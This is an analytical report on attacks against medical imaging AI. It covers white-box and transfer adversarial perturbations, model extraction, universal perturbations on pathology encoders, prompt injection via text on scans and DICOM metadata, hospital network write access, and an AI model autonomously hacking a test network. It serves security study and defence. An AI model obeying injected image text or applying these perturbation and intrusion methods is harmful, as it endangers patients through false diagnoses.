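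Ma and colleagues offered two explanations for the small perturbations. One was that the complex texture of medical images seemed to draw the models' attention to areas unrelated to the diagnosis. The other, which they gave more weight, was that networks designed for everyday photographs are too complex for simpler medical tasks. When they plotted the loss around individual images, it rose much more steeply for medical images than for photographs.

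In *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022) tested whether a model's complexity affects its robustness, using five networks with similar accuracy on unaltered images. Under a projected gradient descent (PGD) attack on chest X-rays, a simple five-layer network had 88.37% accuracy and a ResNet-50 had 0.83%. They recommend that hospitals without the expertise to defend a model choose the smallest one that performs adequately.

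Size is probably not the whole explanation. An eight-layer ResNet kept only 15.07% accuracy in the same test, and three extra layers seem unlikely to account for so large a drop from the five-layer network, which also had a different design. These figures come from the ε at which the gap between networks was widest. Adversarial training also changed the order, making the eight-layer ResNet the most robust on chest X-rays and ResNet-50 the most robust on OCT scans, which show cross-sections of the retina.

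Ma and colleagues also found that the altered medical images were easy to detect. Detectors that examined the network's internal activity separated them from unaltered images with an AUC above 0.98, and a detector trained on one attack recognised the others. But the attacker had tried to fool only the diagnostic model. An attacker who also had the detector's weights could include the detector in the attack's loss function and try to fool both.

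More recent tests still find the weakness, though the figures vary widely with the attack. Gabriel and Yusuf (2026), in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, attacked a chest X-ray model, DenseNet-121, with a one-step method at ε = 0.021. Accuracy on 150 images fell from 89.3% to 62.0%, a much smaller drop than PGD usually causes. Doubling ε gave an accuracy of 64.0%, and the difference between the two results is well within the margin of error. They describe the budget as 2.1% of the intensity range, but they had rescaled the images beforehand. If they applied ε to the rescaled values, the real budget was about 0.5% of the range.

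Vision-language models have the same problem. In *SafeMed-R1*, Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned openly available models to answer questions about eight types of medical image. PGD cut their accuracy from 95% to about 25%. A version that combined adversarial training with other defences was still 84.45% accurate under attack.

### Who has the weights in 2026?

A vendor's engineers need the weights to build and update a product, and a cloud provider may store them to run it. People can now get all or most of a model's weights in other ways too.

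A hospital that runs a model on its own server has a copy on the premises. Encryption can stop staff from copying the files, but other risks may remain. *DivQAT* (2025) describes research on side-channel extraction, which infers details of a model from the behaviour of the hardware running it. This usually requires some access to the machine, so it is more relevant to a device in a clinic than to a remote service.

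Open foundation models, which are general-purpose networks that developers adapt to particular tasks, are a larger change because anyone can download their weights. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) lists public download pages for more than a dozen image models, including RAD-DINO for chest X-rays, RETFound for retinal images, and UNI and Virchow for pathology slides. Google released MedGemma 1.5, which handles several types of medical image, as a starting point for clinical applications, according to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026). Public availability doesn't show how many hospital products use these models.

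How much the attacker gains depends on how the vendor adapted the model. Many products could use a foundation model as an encoder, which converts each image into a list of numbers, and add a small classifier that interprets them. An outsider who can identify the encoder has nearly all of the product's weights if the vendor left it unchanged, but only the weights from which retraining began if the vendor retrained the whole network. The attack on the models of Pramana and colleagues used gradients from the fine-tuned versions, so it doesn't show what someone could do with only the original downloaded weights.

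An attacker who has an encoder's weights may not need the classifier that uses its output. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) describes a universal perturbation, a single pattern that works on many images, made with the weights of an encoder called UNI2-h. The pattern is designed to change the encoder's numerical output as much as possible. A classifier that relies on this output then receives misleading information, whatever disease it is meant to detect. The pattern also degraded six other pathology models whose weights were not used to make it.

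### Copying a model by asking it questions

An attacker without the weights can try to train a substitute, which is called model extraction. They submit many images to the target model, record its outputs, and train their own network to reproduce them. The copy's weights differ from the original's, but the attacker can use the copy's gradients to create adversarial examples and hope that these also fool the original. Some extraction methods need millions of queries, which would be impractical for most people with access to a clinical product.

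In *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025) tried a more realistic limit of 5,000 queries. The attacker saw only the target model's chosen label, without probabilities, and had none of its training data. To copy one target, which classified gallbladder ultrasound images, the researchers queried it with frames from public ultrasound videos. They trained the copy on the target's answers and the remaining unlabelled frames.

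The original was 90.16% accurate, and the most accurate copy was 77.05% accurate. Another copy was less accurate but matched the original's answers more often, on 80.33% of test images. Raj and colleagues note that the most accurate copy outperformed two radiologists, who scored 70.0% and 68.3% on the task, which matters for commercial theft. For an adversarial attack, it matters more whether images that fool the copy also fool the original, but their experiments measured only diagnostic accuracy and agreement.

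At 20 queries a day, an attacker in a clinic would need 250 working days to make even 5,000 queries, and the hospital or vendor might notice images that belonged to no patient. A model would be easier to copy through a service that accepts bulk uploads. Raj and colleagues also tested three defences that alter the target model's answers to mislead a thief. None worked consistently, and when one did make the copy less accurate, it usually made the original less accurate too.

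### What a white-box test measures

White-box tests look for the worst case. Within a given perturbation budget, knowing the weights can only help an attacker, who can always ignore them. A model that withstood every perturbation within the budget would therefore also withstand an attacker with the same budget and no weights.

Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist PGD on small photographs. It kept 46% accuracy under the strongest white-box attack they tried and more than 64% under attacks transferred from other models. Someone who knew only the white-box figure would have overestimated the damage from an attacker without the weights, which is safer than underestimating it.

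This reasoning covers only changes within the budget, and it depends on the test attack coming close to the worst case.

When a model is tested against an attacker who has its weights, a good score is more informative about weaker attackers than a bad one. Mouton and colleagues tested their adversarially trained models with AutoAttack, a strong combination of attacks, at ε = 4/255, and the models kept between 57% and 74% accuracy. Unless AutoAttack missed many errors, attackers with the same perturbation limit and less knowledge should not be able to push accuracy much lower. The researchers' ordinary models scored almost zero, so harmful perturbations exist for nearly every image, but someone without the weights may not be able to find them.

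Robust accuracy also does not measure how likely an attack is. It would be the same whether criminals attacked the model every day or nobody ever did.

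## How much of the attack survives without the weights?

An attacker without a model's weights cannot calculate its gradients, but can still look for a harmful perturbation in three ways. The attacker can make one on a surrogate model and rely on transfer, the tendency of an image that fools one model to fool another. The attacker can also submit altered images to the target model and use its outputs to improve the next attempt, or add a universal perturbation, which is the same pattern for every image. If the model can read text, the attacker can also write an instruction on the scan.

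### Transfer from a surrogate model

Networks trained on the same task often learn similar boundaries between healthy and diseased images, so a perturbation that pushes an image across one network's boundary may also push it across another's. Finlayson and colleagues' black-box attack used a surrogate with the same architecture and training data as the target. Bortsova and colleagues measured how well such attacks work when the attacker has to guess these details.

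They studied three tasks: using retinal photographs to find diabetic retinopathy that needs referral, labelling 14 abnormalities on chest X-rays, and detecting the spread of breast cancer in small patches of lymph node tissue. For each task they trained Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 networks, some from random weights and others from weights pre-trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of everyday photographs. They also split each training set in half, with no patient in both halves, so that they could train a surrogate on the target's images or on different ones.

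The attacker could not query the target, and ε was 0.02 (1% of the intensity range), the largest budget that still looked subtle on all three kinds of image. The table gives the target's AUC, averaged over FGSM, PGD and the two architectures:

| Surrogate compared with target | Retinopathy | Chest X-rays | Pathology |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both pre-trained on ImageNet** | | | |
| No attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
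| Same architecture, same images | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Different architecture, same images | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| **Both started from random weights** | | | |
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same architecture, same images | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same architecture, other patients' images | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Different architecture, same images | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different architecture, half as many images, all from other patients | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

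When the surrogate and target retinopathy models shared an architecture, training images and ImageNet weights, the attack cut the target's AUC from 0.94 to 0.00, so the attacker would have gained almost nothing from having the target's weights. With random starting weights instead, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.44, slightly worse than chance, so the model would be useless if someone attacked every image. When the surrogate also had a different architecture and was trained on a smaller, separate set of images, the AUC fell only to 0.80.

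The chest X-ray models followed the same pattern over a narrower range. The AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.31 in the attacker's best case and from 0.75 to 0.69 in the worst.

Pre-training made the pathology models harder to attack, unlike the models for the other two tasks. When the attacker's and target's networks shared the same architecture and training images, the pathology AUC under attack was 0.61 with pre-training and 0.41 without it. Bortsova and colleagues connect this with how much each task gains from ImageNet. On unattacked images, pre-training raised the AUC by 0.08 for retinopathy and 0.03 for chest X-rays, but did not raise it for pathology. Where pre-training helps, the two networks probably keep more of what they learned from ImageNet and so are more alike. Identical starting weights can't fully explain the pattern, since pre-training also increased transfer between the two architectures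 on the retinal and chest images.

A private dataset may protect a model less than the table suggests. Many developers have far fewer labelled images than these experiments used, which gives them more reason to start from a model pre-trained on ImageNet. In a further test, the retinopathy target was trained on only about 3,900 photographs and the surrogate on ten times as many from other patients. The pre-trained target's AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.13 when the architectures matched and to 0.45 when they differed. The AUC of a target that started from random weights barely changed, from 0.61 to 0.60, but that target had learned too little to be worth attacking. In the same test on chest X-rays, the pre-trained target's AUC fell only from 0.69 to 0.58 with matching architectures.

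In all these tests, both halves of the images came from the same public collection. A company's private scans would probably differ more from anything an outsider could obtain, so attacks could transfer less well.

An attacker without the weights usually also has to make larger changes to the image. Ma and colleagues' white-box attacks succeeded almost completely at 1/255. Bortsova and colleagues used a budget of about 2.6/255 and judged by eye that the changes were already faintly visible on chest X-rays. Tripling the budget lowered the AUC under PGD only from 0.57 to 0.45. They concluded that black-box perturbations become visible before they become highly effective. The pre-trained retinopathy models don't fit that conclusion, because the changes that reversed their ranking were almost imperceptible.

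Newer methods are designed to make perturbations less specific to the surrogate. In *LatAtk*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) alter only the diseased area and target the features that contribute most to the surrogate's decision, which other networks may also use. They report that, on skin and retinal images, their attack transfers better than earlier ones.

### Should vendors keep their designs secret?

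Bortsova and colleagues advise companies not to publish a clinical product's architecture, starting weights or training data details. They say companies should still publish how they tested the model and on what images. They also suggest considering unusual architectures and random starting weights, but only alongside other defences and only if these changes do not make the model much worse.

In their own results with the small retinal dataset, starting from random weights instead of ImageNet weights lowered the AUC on ordinary images from 0.88 to 0.61. Every patient's images would be read by the less accurate model, to prevent an attack that nobody has yet recorded in a hospital.

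Keeping a model's design secret doesn't reduce its accuracy, but it deprives hospitals of information they need. Bortsova and colleagues would withhold details including the mix of patients, the types of scan and the imaging protocols in the training data, which a hospital needs to judge whether a model suits its own patients and machines. A hospital also needs to know which public model a product contains to tell whether a newly published attack affects that product.

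One way to provide this is a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program. AuntMinnieEurope's report from the 2026 European Congress of Radiology includes extending these lists to AI among the countermeasures. Vendors could give the list to hospitals and regulators without publishing it. Outsiders would then still have to guess the components, though a dishonest employee with access to the list would not.

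### Learning from the target's answers

In a query attack, the attacker uses the target itself to find out which changes are harmful. If the target returns a score, they can estimate the gradient without the weights. They change pixel i by a small amount h, submit the image, and see how far the loss moves:

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ [L(x with pixel i raised by h) − L(x)] / h

One such estimate for a 224 × 224 pixel image would take 50,177 queries, one for the original image and one for each pixel. Twenty steps of PGD would take about a million. Practical methods need far fewer queries because they change many pixels at once and keep the combinations that help.

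If the target returns only a label, most small changes to the image leave the output the same. The attacker can instead start from an image that the model already gets wrong and gradually move it towards the scan they want to submit, keeping each change only if the label stays wrong. This also takes many queries, because the attacker learns only whether the label is still wrong from each one.

An attacker can combine queries with a surrogate model. Li and colleagues describe earlier work in which the attacker takes part of the attack from the surrogate and learns the rest from the target's answers.

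The UCSF system meets some of the requirements for a query attack, since it shows confidence scores and accepts studies that clinicians send manually. But every query would have to go through the PACS as a patient's study, so sending large numbers of them would be as impractical as it is for copying a model. A score rounded to a whole percentage would also hide the effect of very small changes. A screening device that reports only whether to refer the patient gives less information, and an insurer's decision on a claim gives one answer per submission. These examples may not be typical, because web searches found no public survey of what hospital products return or how many queries they allow.

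The limits are much looser when a hospital product relies on a general-purpose model that is also sold to the public. An attacker could then open an account and practise on the same model without appearing in the hospital's logs. The model might still respond differently inside the product because of the product's own instructions and preprocessing.

### One pattern for every image

A universal perturbation requires neither queries nor a new pattern for each scan. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* used UNI2-h's weights to make a universal perturbation from 900 small images of colorectal tissue in about 13 minutes on a single workstation.

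To measure the damage, the researchers trained simple classifiers to sort tissue into nine types from the encoder's output. On new images, the pattern reduced accuracy with UNI2-h to 12.27%, close to chance. It also reduced accuracy with other developers' encoders, from 97.23% to 25.52% with Virchow2 and from 96.42% to 48.69% with Prov-GigaPath. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect. On six cancer types from a separate collection, the pattern reduced accuracy by about 20%.

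Perturbations computed for individual images were stronger than the universal pattern on those images, where they reduced accuracy from 97.37% to zero. They worked far less well on other images, where accuracy was still 95.00%. The universal pattern would suit an attacker who can alter images in transit but can't see them in advance.

The attacker also doesn't have to know which encoder a product contains. When the researchers switched between several encoders during optimisation, the pattern was less effective against each of them but affected encoders it hadn't been optimised on more evenly. This weakens the case for keeping the choice of encoder secret.

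In these tests, the pattern could change each colour value by up to 20/255, or 7.8% of the range, about eight times the limit in the main experiments of Bortsova and colleagues. The tests used small images and seven encoders, two from one company and three from another. All seven were vision transformers, networks that divide an image into small squares and process them together. The pattern often shows a grid that lines up with these squares, so its effect may depend on how a product cuts up a full slide. The paper suggests that even proprietary, regulated products are vulnerable, but reports no tests on them.

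### Have shared foundation models made transfer easier?

In 2021, ImageNet weights were often the main thing medical imaging models shared. Today, two products may contain the same medical foundation model. Preparing an attack has become easier. Bortsova and colleagues trained their surrogates on tens of thousands of labelled medical images, whereas the pathology attack needed a downloaded model and 900 images.

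It is harder to establish whether perturbations now transfer better between different models, mainly because the studies used different perturbation budgets. When Bortsova and colleagues raised their budget to 3% of the range, FGSM cut the average AUC of their tissue models from 0.87 to 0.33. Large perturbations therefore transferred well in pathology before foundation models were common. However, the team's surrogates learned from the target's own images, and it computed a separate perturbation for every image. The newer attack did serious damage without either advantage, which suggests that transfer has become easier, but its budget was more than twice as large. Testing old and new models at the same budget would separate the effect of the larger budget from any change in how well perturbations transfer.

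A large recent comparison doesn't resolve this. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) attacked seven networks using four medical datasets. Attacks made on one vision transformer succeeded against another 91.1% to 93.4% of the time. Attacks between convolutional networks, the older type that Bortsova and colleagues used, succeeded 72.0% to 82.4% of the time. But the networks had been trained only on ImageNet, not on the medical tasks, and the researchers counted any wrong label after an attack as a success. Even without an attack, a model guessing at random among the nine tissue types in one dataset would be wrong 89% of the time.

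The small effect of the perturbation budget suggests the same problem. When the budget increased 16-fold, from 2/255 to 32/255, the success rate rose only from 75.5% to 79.0% for convolutional networks and stayed between 91.4% and 92.8% for transformers. Many of the errors were probably there before the attack, although Curl and colleagues take the result as evidence that the size of a perturbation has little to do with its success. Success was higher when the surrogate and the target were the same network, so the attacks did have some effect.

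Vision-language models provide more useful evidence. *When Background Matters* describes perturbations computed using four public versions of CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with text. The perturbations change only the background of a scan, and they move CLIP's features for the scan towards its features for a white image with a false diagnosis written on it. The researchers then showed the altered scans to six other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A language model scored each attack from 0 to 1, with high scores for plausible wrong diagnoses.

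| Target model | Score at ε = 4/255 | Score at ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| MedVLM-R1 | 0.25 | 0.39 |

Attacks made on freely available encoders can therefore affect models whose weights are secret. The two models that reason step by step, Gemini 2.5 Pro and MedVLM-R1, were more resistant. These scores are not the share of scans that the models misread. The main results also compare attacks with one another instead of with unaltered scans, so some of each score may reflect mistakes the models would have made anyway.

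### Writing an instruction on the image

Vision-language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, a much simpler attack. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* explains that the attacker supplies text that the model treats as an instruction instead of as data. The text can be part of an image, and the attacker needs no gradients, surrogate model or queries. The attack doesn't threaten conventional classifiers such as UCSF's hip fracture model, which can't follow written instructions.

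Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested these attacks on images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. The images included CT, MRI and ultrasound scans, endoscopy pictures, skin photographs and tissue slides. They asked four models to describe each image, then repeated the request with an added instruction to report that the organ looked healthy. They placed the instruction in the written question, on the image itself or on the image before it.

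The share of cancers the models missed rose from 35% to 70% for Claude 3 Opus, from 17% to 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 22% to 89% for GPT-4o and from 41% to 92% for Reka Core. The study's 594 attacks reused the same 18 images, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Tiny or low-contrast text worked about as well as obvious text on GPT-4o and Reka Core. On the Claude models, low contrast reduced the share of missed cancers from 69% to 14% for Claude 3 Opus and from 58% to 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Clusmann and colleagues also tried telling the models to behave ethically and asking a second copy of the model to check the first. Neither defence worked on three of the four models, but the ethical instructions reduced the attack success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%.

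More recent models had the same weakness. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, added false text to 100 clips of surgical video and tested models on tasks such as finding bleeding, polyps or forgotten sponges. With text visible throughout the clip, accuracy fell from 80% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 65% to 24% for o4-mini-high and from 70% to 16% for Qwen 2.5-VL. Gemini's accuracy fell less, to 71%, when the text appeared only near the start of the clip. Gemini's output sometimes included a warning that the text didn't match the video.

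Zhang and colleagues then disguised the text as information from the surgical equipment. On ten clips that showed bleeding, this lowered o4-mini-high's accuracy from 80% to 50%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still scored 93%. Asking the models to reason step by step made o4-mini-high easier to fool and Qwen harder to fool. Newer models have replaced all of these, and these models differed too much to predict how a current one would behave without testing it.

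Text in an image can also mislead software that isn't following instructions. *Coupled or Independent?* (Paul, Shovo and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI agent (a system in which a model uses other tools) that diagnoses skin cancer from photographs. An encoder related to CLIP finds similar lesions in a reference collection, and a vision-language model uses them to reach a decision. The researchers wrote faint false diagnoses on the lesions, such as "benign lesion, no malignancy" on a cancer. This text drew the encoder towards lesions that matched the false diagnosis. Text of the same size, contrast and length but with no diagnostic meaning had no detectable effect of this kind.

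The size of the letters after preprocessing made a large difference. The encoder began to respond to text when the letters were between 6 and 10 pixels high. In one example, shrinking the whole photograph to the encoder's input size left them 2.6 pixels high, while cropping to the lesion first left them at 9.1. The retrieved cases and the final answer were both wrong 55% of the time with cropping and 35% without it. A safety check that compares the retrieved cases with the final answer would miss these errors because the two agree. Text at the edge of the photograph did much less harm, since cropping removed it and shrinking made it unreadable.

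A program that looks for text caught 83% of the altered images while flagging 5% of clean ones. Paul and colleagues point out that this works only because the attack consists of text, so it would not detect a faint perturbation. Hospitals also have legitimate reasons to put writing on images. *A pen mark is all you need*, by Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues, examines how such marks in pathology can accidentally act as prompt injections.

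People who can't compute an adversarial example could still carry out this attack. A patient could add faint text to a photograph before a remote consultation, and an outside clinic could add it to scans it sends on a disc. Clusmann and colleagues also describe how a malicious browser extension could change what a doctor sends to an online model.

### Instructions in the DICOM tags

An attacker could also hide instructions in a scan's DICOM tags, where nobody looking at the picture would see them. AuntMinnieEurope calls this a specific vulnerability of medical imaging, but gives no measurements.

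The closest experiment is in *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), which tests a medical application that searches for similar X-ray records and passes them to a language model. In 20 scenarios, the researchers planted instructions in the records' metadata and counted an attack as successful if the output changed in the intended direction, for example by leaving out a finding of Covid-19. This attacker has to get into the collection of records that the application searches, which is harder than adding a tag to one new scan.

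The danger depends on what the software does with the tags. UCSF's hip fracture network receives only numbers derived from the pixels, so an instruction in a tag could not change its diagnosis. A system that gives the study description or clinical notes to a language model is exposed, and the consequences are greater if that model can also order tests or delete records. Brendan Kelly of Great Ormond Street Hospital in London proposes that when an agent reads a document, its permissions should drop to those of the document's author. An instruction hidden in an outside clinic's scan might still distort the report, but the agent could not use the hospital's privileges to carry it out.

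## Can images be altered in storage or in transit?

An attacker needs write access, the ability to change a file, to hide an instruction in a DICOM tag or add a perturbation to the pixels. Without it, an attacker who has a model's weights can calculate a harmful perturbation for a patient's scan but cannot add it to the scan. Write access is enough to delete the scan, swap two patients' names or paste in a tumour, even if the attacker knows nothing about the model.

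The labels white-box, grey-box and black-box describe only what the attacker knows, so a study can use any of them without explaining how the altered image would reach the model. Patients and clinicians who submit their own pictures can alter them beforehand. Anyone else has to get into a hospital's systems to alter its scans.

### Where an attacker could gain write access

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) map the entry points for an attacker in a typical radiology department. The first is the scanner's workstation, usually a Windows PC, which sends finished images to the rest of the hospital. Someone who controls it can alter every scan from that scanner before any other system has a copy. A device on the network link can also alter files in transit. The PACS archive holds the whole hospital's scans, and an intruder may also be able to take control of it through the radiology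 information system, which manages orders and reports.

An attacker could also get in through a router like UCSF's or the AI server behind it. From the router, they could alter both the radiologist's copy of a scan and the model's, but from the AI server they could reach only the model's. Some scans also arrive on DVDs brought by patients or outside doctors, though Mirsky and colleagues consider a swapped disc less likely than a network attack.

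Few of these systems are isolated. An administrative assistant may use the same PC for email and for entering appointments in the PACS, and doctors in other departments need to view scans. An archive with no direct internet connection may therefore still be reachable from the internet through another computer.

The attacker must also alter the file before the radiologist or the model reads it, which may be minutes after the scan. Mirsky and colleagues therefore expect an attacker to install malware that finds and alters the right scan automatically. Altering an old scan would matter only if someone later compared a new one with it.

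### Reading a scan and changing it

Most known failures of imaging security let outsiders read scans. Copying a patient's scans is a serious privacy breach, but it doesn't change the patient's treatment. To cause a wrong diagnosis, an attacker has to alter a scan without anyone noticing. The attacker needs permission to modify the file, or a way to bypass that requirement. The altered file must also open normally, and nobody can compare it with an untouched copy.

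An attacker who can read a server's images cannot always change them. The main DICOM commands let one machine send images to another, search for them and retrieve them, but not edit an image already in the archive. Someone who could only send files would have to send an altered copy and hope that the archive accepted it in place of the original. Products handle such duplicates differently. An intruder with an administrator's password would not face this obstacle.

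According to Mirsky and colleagues, health-care security policies mostly cover who may see the data, and much less whether it is intact.

### The test on a working CT scanner

Mirsky and colleagues tested one of these entry points in a hospital's radiology department, with the hospital's permission. They took 30 seconds to place a small computer between a CT scanner's workstation and the PACS network, then scanned a medical dummy and monitored the traffic between them.

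The workstation sent the scan twice. One copy went unencrypted to an internal service that doctors use to view images in a web browser. The other went to the PACS over TLS (Transport Layer Security), an encryption protocol, but the team could read that copy too. Within ten minutes, the device had also captured the usernames and passwords of more than 27 doctors and other staff, because another system was sending them across the network unencrypted.

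The team reports that it both intercepted and manipulated scans, although its detailed account of the test is mostly about the interception. The copy sent to the web viewer was unprotected, so the device that intercepted it could easily have altered it too. It is less clear whether the device could have altered the PACS copy. TLS 1.2, the version in use, has a setting that leaves messages readable but lets the receiver detect any change. If the hospital used that setting, the device could have read the PACS copy but not altered it unnoticed. With only the web viewer copy altered, a doctor using the viewer might have seen a different scan from the radiologist.

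The test showed that an outsider with brief physical access could intercept traffic between a working scanner and the archive, and that this hospital's network would not have kept the images secret. The stolen passwords may be more worrying, because someone who can log in as staff may be able to change images from elsewhere in the building, and encrypting the link from the scanner wouldn't stop them.

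But the test took place in only one hospital, with a dummy as the only patient. It did not measure how long the device would have stayed hidden in normal use, and it did not involve a diagnosis. The team tested radiologists and a cancer-screening model separately from the hospital test, on scans in which CT-GAN had added or removed tumours.

The finding that image traffic was unencrypted probably does apply more widely. When the researchers asked why, they learned that hospitals do not commonly encrypt images on their internal networks. Old scanners, databases and viewers often can't handle encryption, and some hospitals wrongly assume that a PACS without an internet connection doesn't need it.

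### How many imaging servers can anyone reach?

An attacker may be able to alter scans over the internet, without entering the hospital. In 2019, Mirsky and colleagues searched Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and found 1,849 DICOM servers and 842 PACS servers. They also cite a researcher at the security company McAfee who had shown that an intruder could view and modify a patient's 3D scans through the web portals of such servers.

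In *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, Huq and Alves reported finding 3,627 DICOM servers in more than 100 countries in November and December 2025, about twice the earlier count. About a third were in the United States, and 31% ran on cloud platforms. Huq and Alves work for Trend Micro, which sells products to protect such systems, but they counted only servers that gave a valid DICOM response and filtered out likely honeypots, which are decoys that security researchers set up to attract intruders.

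Counts of exposed servers have varied. A team at Massachusetts General Hospital found nearly 2,800 unprotected servers in 2016, over 800 of them fully open to outside computers, according to AuntMinnie's *Unprotected DICOM servers remain a security risk*. In 2023, the security company Aplite found more than 3,800, with information on about 16 million patients, as TechRadar's *Millions of patient scans and health records leaked online* reports. The teams searched in different ways, so the low figure for 2019 may reflect a quick search rather than a real improvement. The counts suggest that the problem has lasted for a decade despite repeated warnings. For example, HC3's *Picture Archiving Communication Systems (PACS) Vulnerabilities* (2021), a US health department alert, urged hospitals to patch PACS servers that were still visible online two years after researchers had disclosed a flaw.

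None of these figures shows how many servers would let a stranger alter a patient's scan. Huq and Alves worked from Shodan's records and did not examine the servers. Rapid7's *Your MRI is Online* identified more than 30 exposed systems in the UK but confirmed only that they responded. Aplite's results are evidence that outsiders could read patient data. Some of the 3,627 servers belong to universities or government bodies, and some run software popular in research, so these may hold no scans that a doctor is waiting to read.

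Even so, the security settings that outsiders can observe are poor. DICOM machines address one another by short names, and 99.56% of the servers in the 2025 count accepted connections addressed to a generic default name. A server that doesn't check these names lacks even a basic filter, though the names aren't passwords. Huq and Alves also found 321 copies of a 2009 version of one viewing program. Overall, 44% of the servers were in groups running identical software, so an attacker who found a way into one could try it on many others.

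### Flaws in imaging software

Recalls and security warnings give more direct evidence about write access because they often describe what an intruder could do. In a medical device recall, the maker often corrects the software and leaves the product in use.

*FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk* (Yesil, 2026) describes a flaw in Intelerad's PACS that could let an attacker take over an administrator's session, then change or delete study data and lock other users out. The FDA put the recall in Class 2, the middle of its three levels of seriousness, and Intelerad told hospitals to restrict access while it prepared a fix. As of December 2026, web searches turn up FDA entries for other IntelePACS recalls, over faults unrelated to security, but not for this one, so the details rest on Yesil's short account.

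FDA entries do confirm similar flaws in GE HealthCare's Centricity Universal Viewer. According to the FDA, GE issued a correction in 2025 because someone could discover the login that its service engineers used and might then manipulate patient data. The same viewer was recalled in 2026 because the software could expose a user's login on the workstation itself, which might also allow someone to manipulate data, according to the FDA entry. The 2026 recall covers more than 2,000 units worldwide, and interim advice included logging out of the viewer when not using it, according to Murphy, in *'Cybersecurity vulnerability' spurs FDA recall of GE HealthCare image viewers*.

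Scanner systems and free imaging software have also had security flaws. *GE HealthCare recalls 24 Revolution Apex CT systems over cybersecurity vulnerability* (Iversen, 2026) reports a flaw in how a server connected to these scanners checked users' identities. SecurityWeek covered a warning from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, about Orthanc, a free DICOM server. Older versions did not require a password by default when the owner switched on remote access, which could allow an outsider to modify records. One of the researchers credited with the finding had seen 615 copies exposed to the internet.

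For attacks on AI, the most relevant flaw is in MONAI Label, open-source software that uses AI to help people label medical images. *MONAI Label CVE-2026-133968* (2026), by the security company Suriq, explains that the flaw lets someone without a login write files anywhere on the server. If the server also stores models, an attacker could replace their weights. Suriq adds that CISA has listed the flaw as known to have been exploited. But the attackers may have wanted something other than to tamper with models, such as the server's computing power, and many copies of MONAI Label probably run in research groups, away from patient care.

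A recall or warning shows only that someone could have changed images. Some of these flaws are harder to exploit than others. The 2026 GE flaw, for example, exposes a login only to someone who already has access to the workstation. But the affected products come from several makers and include a PACS, viewers and an AI tool, so it is unsafe to assume that an intruder in a hospital network could only read scans. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026), which reports a talk by four contributors to new US cybersecurity guidelines for imaging, describes radiology departments as particularly vulnerable.

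### AI models that break into networks

Until recently, getting from an ordinary office PC to a hospital's archive took a skilled person. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) suggests that this is changing. The institute, a government research body, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike earlier test networks, it had been through a security review and had no route deliberately left for an attacker to find. The institute instructed OpenAI's models to find a way in by themselves.

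GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

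The conditions favoured the model. No security team was watching the network, and a setup mistake gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the safeguards meant to stop the public version from helping with such attacks.

That last condition is only somewhat reassuring, because people can remove the safeguards from models whose weights they can download. In the AI Security Institute's 2025 evaluations, such models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones in cyber skills, and a later evaluation found a smaller gap. The institute cautions that these results do not predict whether downloadable models will match the most recent advances.

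A hospital could be harder to break into than Zero Energy if it has staff or software watching for intruders. But it also has scanners that rarely receive updates, so an attacker could use a known, unpatched flaw instead of having to discover a new one. The test also ended with control of a company network, whereas an attacker in a hospital would still have to find the right patient's scan and alter it convincingly before anyone read it. The result therefore matters mainly for outside criminals, who start with no access. Getting in may soon become much easier for them, but their reasons to prefer ransomware remain.

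### What encryption stops

TLS protects files as they travel. The receiving machine proves its identity with a digital certificate, and in stricter configurations the sender does too. The two machines then agree on secret keys, which they use to encrypt each message and attach a check value. A device that intercepts the traffic gets only encrypted data. If it changes anything, the check fails and the receiver rejects the message.

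If the hospital in the CT-GAN test had used TLS properly for both copies of the scan, the device between the scanner and the network could have blocked the images but not read or altered them. TLS protects only one link at a time, though. A router like UCSF's has to decrypt each image to read its tags, then encrypt it again for the next machine. Someone who controls the router, the archive or the scanner's workstation can change the image while it is unencrypted on that machine.

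DICOM has supported TLS since 1999, but only five (0.14%) of the 3,627 servers that Huq and Alves counted used the port reserved for it. The true share may be slightly higher because hospitals can run TLS on other ports. These servers were also open to the internet, so they are likely to be worse protected than average. For internal hospital networks, the best evidence is still from 2019, when Mirsky and colleagues learned that encryption was uncommon.

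### What hashes and signatures stop

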